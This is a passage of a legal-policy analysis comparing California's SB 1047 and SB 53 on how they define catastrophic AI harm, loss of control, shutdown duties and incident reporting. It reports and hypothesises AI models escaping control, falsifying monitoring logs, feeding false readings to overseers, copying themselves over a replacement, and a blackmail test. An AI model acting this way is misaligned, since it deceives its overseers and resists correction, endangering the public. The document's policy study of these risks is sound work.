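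The August amendments addressed a third problem, dangerous instructions assembled from public sources. If a model is asked how to make a dangerous virus and repeats what an encyclopedia contains, the exclusion applies under every version of the bill. Suppose instead that it reads sixty obscure but public virology papers, picks out the few steps that matter, corrects an error in one of them and produces a procedure that an amateur can follow. The February test would have covered this, since the amateur could not have done it alone. The June wording, "otherwise publicly accessible", gave the developer a decent argument that nothing secret had been revealed. The August wording removed that argument by basing the test on what an "ordinary person" could reasonably get. Calvin used almost this example, and wrote that an expert synthesis of obscure papers that led to the release of a bioweapon would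 count as a critical harm.

The exclusion for public information still had a gap, because it ruled out only covered models and their derivatives as sources, which left smaller models. If a free model below the computing threshold could give an ordinary person the same procedure, the information was arguably public, and the exclusion would have grown as small models improved. SB 53 closed this gap by requiring a source "other than a foundation model", a category that includes smaller general-purpose models. It also replaced the ordinary-person standard with a test of whether the information is public "in a substantially similar form". It is less clear how that test applies to a procedure assembled from sixty papers, though the assembled procedure is not obviously similar in form to its scattered parts.

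### Where loss of control remained

The legislature warned about AI that is not "properly subject to human controls" in its third finding, which did not change between February and September. The examples that follow are biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The Assembly committee was blunter in June. It presented the amended bill as a strong basis for overseeing developers, given the danger of a "loss of control of autonomous AI systems" that could end in human extinction. The quoted phrase came from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. When Wiener defended the bill two months later, he mentioned only pathogens and cyberattacks.

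The operative text was somewhere between the two descriptions. Loss of control was not one of the four harms, but it could fall under the third item, if a poorly supervised model did something criminal on a very large scale, or under the cyber item, which covered attacks that a model conducted by itself. The developer's duties concerned the *risk* of such harms, so they applied before any damage occurred. If testing showed that a model tended to break out of its environment and attack other systems, the developer would have had to consider whether that could lead to one of these harms before releasing it.

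Early versions were more explicit about harm caused by the model itself. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a rule against starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Strangely, the rule on release mentioned only an individual. The June rewrite improved the release rule by extending it to any risk that the model would "cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text lists precautions to take before training but no longer bans starting it, which weakened the bill for anyone worried about what a model might do during training.

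The final bill covered models that never leave the company better than the Romney bill did. Its rules applied before a developer used a model for any purpose "not exclusively related" to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. They would have applied, for example, before a company used an unreleased model to write its own software.

Before training, a developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, and had to write down the conditions for doing so. The February version covered all copies of the model on all computers in a person's "custody, control, or possession". Open-source developers feared they would have to build a kill switch into software that strangers had downloaded. The committee rewrote the definition so that the switch could be in the hardware, and assured developers that the duty applied only to "rogue models they themselves control".

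The committee was thinking of copies in other people's hands when it limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer", but on the plain meaning of the words, the limit would also exclude a model that had escaped to outside servers. The bill partly addressed this by also requiring companies that rent out large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability. But that requirement applied only when a customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a copy takes far less. The shutdown duty was therefore most useful before an escape, when a developer noticed that something was wrong and could still stop the model.

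The bill also required a developer's testing procedure to address the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model in a way that might cause a critical harm. Developers had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to that model, which would help investigators after an attack that nobody had ordered.

The broadest treatment of loss of control was in the reporting rules. Developers had to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. The final text lists four kinds:

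- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or "escape" of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Read alone, the first kind is very broad, and would cover a model that runs a web search nobody requested. The February text narrowed it by requiring "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". The final text instead required that an incident of any of the four kinds "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", but did not require that anyone be hurt. SB 53 does not require a developer to report a harmless escape that involved no deception, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report within three days if the escape had demonstrably made a critical harm more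 likely.

Enforcement of this duty was weak, though. The August amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that concealed a harmless escape could have faced a court order, but probably not a fine unless the attorney general could show imminent danger to the public.

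## The 2024 argument over whether SB 1047 was about science fiction

The loudest disputes about SB 1047 in the summer of 2024 concerned paperwork and lawsuits. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings commentary, covers four things that opponents got wrong: how sure developers had to be that a model was safe, whether an honest mistake counted as perjury, whose models needed a shutdown switch, and whether the bill applied to startups. None of these is about whether the disasters in the bill could happen. That was a smaller argument, in which Wiener relied on the bill's definition of critical harm to show that his bill was not about killer robots.

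### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, noting that she rarely gave California's legislature her views on state bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She objected that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", so the bill would hold developers to standards and tests that were still unfinished. She also said it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable" ones, such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes and job losses.

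Calling a risk "hypothetical" is a different complaint from calling it "existential". An existential risk threatens humanity's survival, so a pandemic that killed a million people would not qualify. But Lofgren's doubts covered the misuse parts of the definition as well as rogue machines. In her next sentence, she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons resulting from advanced models, and cited a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues.

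Wiener replied on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He complained that opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" preoccupied with threats out of "Terminator". Whatever the debate about such risks, he wrote, they "are not the focus of this legislation". He described the bill's subjects, new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banks, as "severe and very tangible risks" and the harms as "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". He did not say that rogue AI was impossible, or that the bill had nothing to do with it.

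He also had to show that the weapons were not hypothetical, and he relied mostly on the opinions of experts and companies to do it. One expert who had tested a model intensively said that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected that models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named CBRN weapons as a potential threat from their own models, and NIST, the federal standards agency, listed them as an area of concern.

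Lofgren had asked for evidence of harm that had already happened, and Wiener answered with evidence that it was becoming possible. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who supported the bill, thought her demand made no sense. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) pointed out that no one had claimed AI had already caused mass casualties, and that the bill was meant to prevent them. He added that there is also little evidence of mass casualties from bioengineering, and that this is not a good reason to leave it unregulated. This is a fair reply to the demand for past victims, but it does not settle how strong a forecast has to be before a legislature acts on it, which was the stronger part of Lofgren's objection.

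Her complaint that the bill neglected present-day harms was easier to answer. Wiener wrote that Congress often bundles related proposals, while California's legislature votes on them one by one. He listed nine other AI bills then pending, on subjects such as deepfakes and automated decisions. Lessig compared the complaint to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods.

### Esvelt's demonstration

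Three days after Wiener's reply, and one day before a hearing that could have killed the bill, Esvelt took part in a demonstration for lawmakers in Sacramento about AI and engineered viruses. He then spoke at a press conference with Wiener. According to Courthouse News' *California AI regulation bill heads to must-pass hearing*, he said a virus worried him more than a traditional bioweapon like anthrax because an attacker has to spread anthrax over a city, but to cause a pandemic "you need to infect a handful of people."

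Esvelt admitted that the models of the time were not good enough to help anyone do this, because they still made errors that would mislead an attacker. He thought they might become dangerous in two to five years if progress continued at the same rate. He called the risk small, but added that "small does not mean zero". Some of his colleagues did not share his fear.

This did not prove that the bill was premature, because the models Esvelt was describing were too small for SB 1047 to cover. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had judged in June that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model the year before, was unlikely to be able to cause a critical harm. Both Esvelt's forecast and the bill were about the next few generations of models.

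The forecast has held up fairly well. Its window opened in August 2026, and by then several companies had added the safeguards against helping novices that the International AI Safety Report describes. Ari Kagan, an adviser to one of the bill's sponsors, argued at the event that the experts' disagreement was a reason to pass the bill, since the required tests would show whether a model had the dangerous ability. That is a better argument than relying on Esvelt's dates, because if Esvelt was wrong, the tests would find nothing and the developer could release its model.

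Wiener's own argument that day was weaker. He asked why opponents would fight a bill about something they believed was fiction, and answered that they knew the threat was real. Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a similar argument a week earlier in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), writing that if the risks were really science fiction, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them". But a company that thinks a threat is imaginary still has to pay for audits and lawyers, so it has a reason to object. The professors' other argument did not depend on anyone's motives. They conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but said the risks were probable and serious enough to justify testing. They also wrote that AI agents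 acting without human direction would make misuse more dangerous, a subject Wiener's letter left out.

### The committee's version in June

In June, the Assembly committee had introduced the same bill very differently. It opened its analysis with three paragraphs from the employees' open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and adopted the letter's warning about loss of control and extinction.

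The committee also wrote that the need for regulation was especially urgent because of "the existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses". To illustrate those risks, it reprinted much of a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The excerpt included the question of whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The committee then quoted the one-sentence statement in which the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

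The committee's June analysis described the worst outcome the bill might help prevent, while Wiener's August letter described the harms the bill named, so a reader could reasonably have thought they concerned two different bills. The bill's text gave some support to both accounts. It listed weapons and cyberattacks, but it also included a clause on crimes by poorly supervised models, a shutdown requirement, and a requirement to report escaped model weights.

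The extinction language came from the committee and the letters it quoted, however, so Wiener was not exactly retreating from his own words. His own statement in the same analysis is bland and mentions neither extinction nor weapons. He promised "responsible, appropriate guardrails" and talked about benefits for medicine and wildfire forecasting.

If Newsom had signed the bill, the committee analysis might have mattered in court, because California judges often consult such analyses when a statute is unclear. A lawyer arguing that the catch-all clause covered an escaped model could have cited it. The developer's lawyer could have cited Wiener's letter, though judges usually give less weight to one legislator's view.

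### What the sponsors told different audiences

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that promote it and often help write it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organization. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement. But in the June analysis, it argued that without a clear framework, Californians' safety could be imperiled and "the nation's security could be seriously harmed". Encode Justice also wrote about national security. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, told Bloomberg the bill focused on national security, particularly critical infrastructure.

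At a town hall earlier in 2024, Kagan of Economic Security, which usually works on corporate power, said that companies would have to test for an "extraordinarily narrow subset of extreme risks", such as help with bioweapons or attacks on infrastructure. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* also reports Wiener's answer to people who wanted to punish the misuse of AI instead of regulating models. He said that the harms in the bill were already illegal, but that this would not stop a terrorist organization, and that prosecuting someone after a catastrophe is too late.

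Supporters outside the legislature spoke more freely about existential risk. Before the August 15 hearing, *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the bill would help "decrease existential risk". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members prioritize the dangers of AI.) After the veto, *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the bill as making AI companies reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had moved toward Wiener's language since its pause letter. In his statement on the veto, its director, Aguirre (2024), spoke of "cyberattacks, autonomous crimes, and biological weapons".

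Critics were right to suspect that many supporters had a larger worry in mind, but this does not show that anyone was lying. Someone who fears extinction has good reason to support a bill about germ weapons, because most lists of existential risks include engineered pandemics and a developer that tests its models carefully for one danger is more likely to notice another.

### Critics who were not persuaded

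Many opponents called the weapons risks hypothetical. Two days after Lofgren's letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised it and repeated the complaint that the bill "overly emphasizes hypothetical risks". In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight trade associations and think tanks quoted the clause on CBRN weapons and called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had ever used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. They cited a study which concluded that language models cannot learn new skills independently and therefore pose no existential threat. That study is about models becoming dangerous by themselves. It has no bearing on whether a model can explain a laboratory procedure to a terrorist, so the groups had quoted the weapons clause and then argued against a science fiction scenario.

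The bill's critics had a better argument, that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Andrew Ng made the same case in more detail in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024). He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wrote that a motor maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb, so the law should regulate applications. He also warned the governor against "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms".

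The misuse definition made the bill more vulnerable to this argument. When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the user is the obvious person to punish, and the developer can object to answering for a stranger's actions. A model that escapes and attacks a power station has no user to blame, so the developer is the natural defendant. By talking only about misuse, Wiener gave up the case in which regulating developers was easiest to defend. He and Kagan still had a reply to Ng, because a motor is an ordinary part that a bomb maker can easily buy elsewhere, while a frontier model might supply expertise the attacker lacks. Esvelt had tried to find out whether models would do that.

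Other critics thought that the talk of pathogens and power grids hid a different worry. Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things", Goldman reported. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name", and that its community had built its worldview on two ideas: AI that pretends to be friendly while planning to kill people, and AI that rapidly improves itself. He did not claim that the bill's text contained these ideas. He summarized it as liability for major crimes that third parties commit with a model.

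A judge would have applied the bill's definition, whatever its drafters believed. Ball's point was stronger for the parts of SB 1047 that left room for interpretation, such as the catch-all clause and the official guidance that developers would have to consider, because people who believed in an intelligence explosion might read them broadly. He cited funding and personal connections, but the committee's analysis would have been stronger evidence because it showed legislators themselves connecting the bill to extinction.

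Ball also wrote that the Romney framework showed the influence of "doomer thought", although it did not require tests for loss of control. He objected to the framework because he considered it a de facto ban on open-source frontier models, and to Biden's order because it used computing power as a threshold. No list of harms would have made much difference to a critic like Ball, who cared mainly about which models the government regulated and how.

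Mark Lemley, the law professor who thought the bill was aimed at "rogue AI", may not have noticed the change in emphasis. In the Stanford Law School interview, given after the bill had passed, he pointed to its "off switch" for AI that went rogue. The bill did include a shutdown duty, so his reading was plausible but incomplete. He also worried about applying such safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry, but the bill would have done that only if the computing power used to train the AI had cost more than $100 million.

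OpenAI argued that a bill focused on national security risks such as CBRN weapons was a matter for the federal government, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. Wiener had invited this argument by describing the harms as national security risks and quoting Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. He answered that Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation in decades, which was accurate but did not make defense a state responsibility. A bill about companies losing control of their own products would have looked more like ordinary product safety, which states routinely regulate.

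### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill without calling it science fiction. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He disagreed with people who said that there was "no problem here to solve", or that the state had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. The second disagreement put him at odds with OpenAI's argument about jurisdiction, although he thought a California-only approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

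Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He gave no example, but the obvious one is a model trained on biological data. Biden's order had set a reporting threshold for such models a thousand times lower than the general one, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. The objection is stronger against a bill about misuse than against one about loss of control, because a narrow biology model could help a poisoner, but it is hard to imagine one copying itself to outside servers and resisting shutdown. Newsom also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk environment or makes critical decisions, a milder form of Ng's argument about applications.

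Newsom did not criticize the definition of critical harm in his veto message. He did not discuss the list of weapons, the $500 million threshold or the clause on crimes by a model, and he did not mention extinction or AI escaping control. Legislators drafting a new bill could not tell from the message whether he considered any of the four harms too speculative.

Newsom repeatedly demanded evidence, complaining that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and praising federal work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren's letter to Wiener contains the same eight words. This may be a coincidence, but she and seven other House Democrats had also written to Newsom on August 15 to ask for a veto. She welcomed his decision in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), saying that any framework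 for AI risk "should be based on empirical data". In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and complained that Newsom's office had not raised its objections while there was still time to amend the bill.

### What the reframing achieved in 2024

The reframing probably won few votes. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 to 1 in May, well before Wiener's letter about "Terminator". Nine senators voted against the final text in August, but heavy lobbying in between is a likely reason for the added opposition, so it isn't evidence that the reframing hurt the bill.

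The bill's text had included the weapons since February, so the press could learn about them without Wiener's letter. On July 2, the Associated Press reporter Nguyễn (2024) was already describing the bill as a way to stop people from using AI to wipe out the electric grid or build chemical weapons. Reporters sometimes mixed the language of existential risk with that of specific harms. In late August, Brice (2024) wrote in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* that supporters feared "existential threats", and gave risks to critical infrastructure and the creation of nuclear weapons as examples.

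Wiener's correction had its clearest effect on what opponents said. Lessig quotes a later version of the House members' complaint, probably from their August 15 letter to Newsom, that the bill was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". Lofgren's earlier letter had only the second half of this phrase. Wiener had persuaded the members that the bill was about misuse, within four days if the date is right, but they objected to the misuse scenarios too and still did not think the bill was needed.

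Newsom's message was more useful to Wiener. Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom wrote that catastrophic risk from AI was a real problem and that safety protocols "must be adopted". The bill's language about weapons may have made this easier to write, but scientists and AI companies had also warned about the risk, and Newsom never explained why he took it seriously.

The reframing was a setback for anyone concerned about loss of control, because the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, stopped defending the provisions that dealt with it. The closest he came to defending them was a phrase in his press releases. His office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* lists cyberattacks, weapons and AI being used to "unleash automated crime". That phrase describes someone using AI to commit crimes, but the clause in the bill also covered crimes that nobody had asked a model to commit.

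## SB 53: California's "catastrophic risk" and its control clause

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill also written by Scott Wiener. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 lists evading human control as one of three ways a model can cause a catastrophe. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), it passed the Assembly 59 to 7, while SB 1047 had drawn 16 votes against. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, calls it the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety.

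SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 did, which probably made it easier to pass. It does not prohibit the release of any model. A large developer mostly has to publish a safety framework and then follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

### The three pathways

Under the text in AGORA, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and its threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

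- it provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- it acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- it evades the control of its frontier developer or user.

SB 53 replaces SB 1047's undefined "mass casualties" with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries combined, so an attack with 20 dead and 35 badly injured would exceed it. The $1 billion threshold for property damage also applies to every pathway. A dirty bomb that killed nobody but contaminated a port would qualify if it did enough property damage, although it is doubtful whether lost trade counts.

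The cyberattack pathway covers only attacks without meaningful human supervision. If a criminal gang uses a model to write malware and directs it step by step against the electric grid, the danger is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if hundreds of people could die. This is strange, because AI-assisted attacks on the grid were one of Wiener's standard examples in 2024. The attack might qualify if the gang's supervision was not "meaningful", for example if the gang named a target and left the rest to the model. The gap may matter little for testing, since a developer that measures how well a model can hack alone also learns a good deal about how much the model would help a criminal.

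The control clause requires no weapon, crime or cyberattack, and it applies even when people were supervising the model. For example, a city might use a model to manage the chemicals at a water treatment plant and tell it to cut costs, with engineers checking its work. The model learns that the engineers interrupt it when alarms go off, so it starts sending them false readings that look normal, and 60 people die of poisoning. SB 53 would cover the risk of such an event because the model evaded its user's control, even though nobody attacked a computer. SB 1047's clause on crimes by poorly supervised models would probably have missed it, because the engineers were supervising the model and the deaths would be hard to call murder.

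In most other scenarios, an escaped model would have to hack something or help somebody build a weapon before it could hurt 50 people, so the other pathways would often apply too. SB 53 has no catch-all clause, so only the control clause could cover a disaster the drafters did not foresee, and only if the model evaded someone's control.

SB 53 defines twelve terms, but "evading", "control" and "cyberattack" are not among them. "Evading" suggests an action by the model, so it is unclear whether the clause covers a model that nobody can stop because the off switch has failed. The phrase "developer or user" is also awkward when the two want different things. If a user persuades a model to break its safety rules, a lawyer could argue that the model has evaded the developer's control, even though it is obeying the user. That reading would bring a lot of ordinary misuse under the clause. The more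 natural reading is that the user did the evading, but courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help anyone arguing for the broader reading.

### What does not count

SB 53 has two exclusions besides the one for public information. One covers the lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer does not have to count the risk that the military will lawfully use its model in a cyber operation. The other covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

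A separate one-sentence section near the end of the chapter excludes losses in the value of equity from property damage, though money that a model steals from a bank still counts. The exclusion is necessary because the law defines property to include intangible property, such as shares in a company.

### What the governor's experts contributed

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025, and endorsed no particular bill.

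It contributed mainly to the duties in SB 53. In a letter reprinted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors matched four of its recommendations with parts of the bill: published safety plans, published results of tests before release, an incident reporting system, and whistleblower protections.

Its influence on the list of harms is harder to find. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, presents the definition as a response to the group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what people already accept from technologies such as search engines. But the definition includes no general comparison with a search engine. It comes closest with the term "expert-level" in the weapons pathway and the exclusion for public information, which was not yet in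 the bill in July. All the main parts of the definition except the control clause had precedents in SB 1047.

The group's report did help the case for the control clause, because it listed loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks as risks with "unclear but growing evidence". Newsom had demanded evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, and this assessment came from his own experts. Senator Scott Wiener's statement to the committee mentioned the "growing evidence" but left out "unclear". After the bill passed, his office's *What They Are Saying* quoted another passage, in which the group wrote that the evidence for both weapons risks and "loss of control concerns" had grown since its March draft.

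The group also warned that sufficiently capable systems may learn to deceive people and get around their safety mechanisms. It concluded that oversight should cover how companies use their models internally as well as what they release. The Assembly committee cited this passage to justify the bill's rules on internal use.

In July 2025, the committee explained loss of control very differently than it had in 2024, when it quoted letters about human extinction at length. It began with a boat-racing video game in which an AI system found that it could score more points by driving in circles and catching fire than by finishing the race. It compared this to Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom fetches water until it floods the workshop. Then it described laboratory results, including a model copying its own code over the version meant to replace it. The committee still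 included the extinction statement at the end of the passage, after acknowledging that experts disagree about "rogue or deceptive AI".

(The committee had to correct one of these examples. In July it wrote that Anthropic's Claude "blackmailed" an engineer in a test. By September this had become "indicated an intent to blackmail".)

Wiener still preferred to talk about weapons. At a hearing on September 11, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked him what the bill could prevent that might "destroy the human race". According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he named CBRN weapons and AI that could help someone bring down the banks or the power grid. He said these concerns had come from the AI labs. He also mentioned chatbots that encourage children to commit suicide, but admitted that the bill might not cover them.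 He did not mention the control clause, the part of the definition closest to her question. The bill no longer covered his grid example unless the model carried out the attack without meaningful supervision.

### From July to September 2025

The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May, when it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The requirement to publish safety plans arrived in July, a few weeks after the working group's report. In the July 8 version, a catastrophic risk was one of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, through an incident involving a "dangerous capability". The bill defined this as the capacity of a model to do any of four things:

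- provide expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack;
- commit extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony "with limited human intervention";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The committee's amendments later that month cut the casualty figure from 100 to 50. The committee discussed most of its changes at length but gave no reason for this one, and introduced the marked-up text as "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". The lower figure widened the definition on paper, but it hardly matters in practice, since nobody can forecast a disaster accurately enough to say it would kill 70 people and not 120.

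By September 5 the definition was narrower in several other ways. The July text counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a long series of small thefts could have added up to $1 billion. The final text counts only a single incident. The wording on human involvement changed from "limited" intervention to "no meaningful" oversight, and the list no longer covered a criminal who merely used a model's help in a cyberattack.

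The separate term "dangerous capability" also disappeared. In its September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the committee described this as "collapsing" one definition into another. Under the July amendments, a developer would have had to publish the threshold at which it considered a model to have a dangerous capability, and to tell the attorney general the first time a model reached it. Since the capacity to evade control was a dangerous capability, a developer would have needed a threshold for it whether or not anyone expected it to kill 50 people. The enacted law requires thresholds only for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", so a developer needs one for evading control only if someone at the company connects that ability to a mass-casualty event.

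The final law dropped two other provisions on control. The July amendments would have required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they controlled, a mild replacement for SB 1047's shutdown duty. They would also have required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, which companies now submit confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

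The legislature also became more cautious in describing the danger. Its July findings cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law changed this to "concern" for all three.

The committee wrote that these cuts were meant "to address opposition concerns", and Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that the last round came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, which gave his staff a lot of leverage.

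The remaining opponents hardly objected to the list of harms. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained about penalties, deadlines and trade secrets, and said that by focusing on big companies the bill failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". A year earlier, other industry groups had called the harms in SB 1047 "entirely theoretical". The new argument suited the large companies that the letter's signatories represent, so it is weak evidence that the industry had changed its mind, but in making it the signatories conceded that the catastrophes in the definition could happen.

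### The four critical safety incidents

The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue, although the law sets a fine for failing to report only for the larger ones. The July amendments would have required many more reports than the law does:

| Event | July amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Report | No report |
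| A model that its developer cannot stop takes $400 million from bank accounts | Report | No report |
| A model that its developer cannot stop disables a hospital's computers, and one patient is injured | Report | Report |
| A model falsifies its developer's monitoring logs, which shows that a catastrophe is materially more likely | Report | Report |
| A model hides a trivial rule violation from its developer's monitoring | Report | No report |
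| A model falsifies logs in a test designed to provoke this | No report | No report |
| A model first reaches the developer's own threshold for a dangerous capability | Report | No report |

Developers now have to report the theft of a model's weights to the state only if it leads to injury or death. By the time someone has used a stolen copy to hurt a person, the developer may have no way of knowing that its model was involved.

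The category of harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also omits near misses, so the gap affects misuse as well as loss of control. The committee gave an example of an event that a developer should report to the police at once: "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". But under the law's plain wording, a weapon that has not yet hurt anyone is not harm. The 24-hour rule does not help, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. A responsible company would call the police anyway, but the definition does not seem to require it.

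Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the July version of the bill, financial damage was enough, so the $400 million theft was reportable. Now it would be reportable only if the total exceeded $1 billion, because a catastrophic risk would then have materialized. It seems odd to require a report on a model that injures one person but not on one that nobody can stop and that has already emptied thousands of accounts.

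A model deceiving its developer is the exception, since this can be reportable even when nobody has been hurt. Wiener's office called this a "world-first requirement" and gave the example of a model that lies, during routine testing, about how well its controls against helping with bioweapons are working. The eventual harm in that example would still come from misuse.

There is a decent argument for treating deception more strictly than an escape, because once a model has deceived the people who monitor it, they can no longer trust their other evidence about it, including the tests that found it safe. But the clause has two large limits. First, it excludes anything that happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and most of the known cases of AI deception, including most of the laboratory examples in the committee's analysis, come from such evaluations. The exclusion is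 reasonable, because otherwise the companies that looked hardest for deception would have the most to report, but it means the state will mainly receive reports of deception that surprised the developer. Second, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the developer has to judge whether a particular lie made the death or serious injury of more than 50 people more likely. In many cases it can reasonably decide that the lie did not.

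The state may learn of some near misses from employees. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. These protections also apply to foundation models below the computing threshold if the company is a frontier developer. An employee who saw a model copy itself to an outside server could tell the attorney general without waiting for an injury. But the September amendments removed protection for contractors, including the outside testers whom companies hire to look for such behavior.

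### How developers' frameworks treat control

SB 53 also mentions control in its requirements on internal use, and this mention may be the most useful. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how the developer reviews those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, often to write code, so internal use would give a model its first chances to get around its overseers.

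The committee wrote that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A company could in theory publish a framework with one vague sentence on oversight.

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The company was the first major developer to publish one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control", and uses a tiered system to evaluate a model's capabilities in each area. "Sabotage" is arguably broader than the law's "evading", since a model could secretly ruin safety research without evading anyone's control. Anthropic had supported the bill and told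 legislators that the bill would formalize practices the company and many of its competitors already followed.

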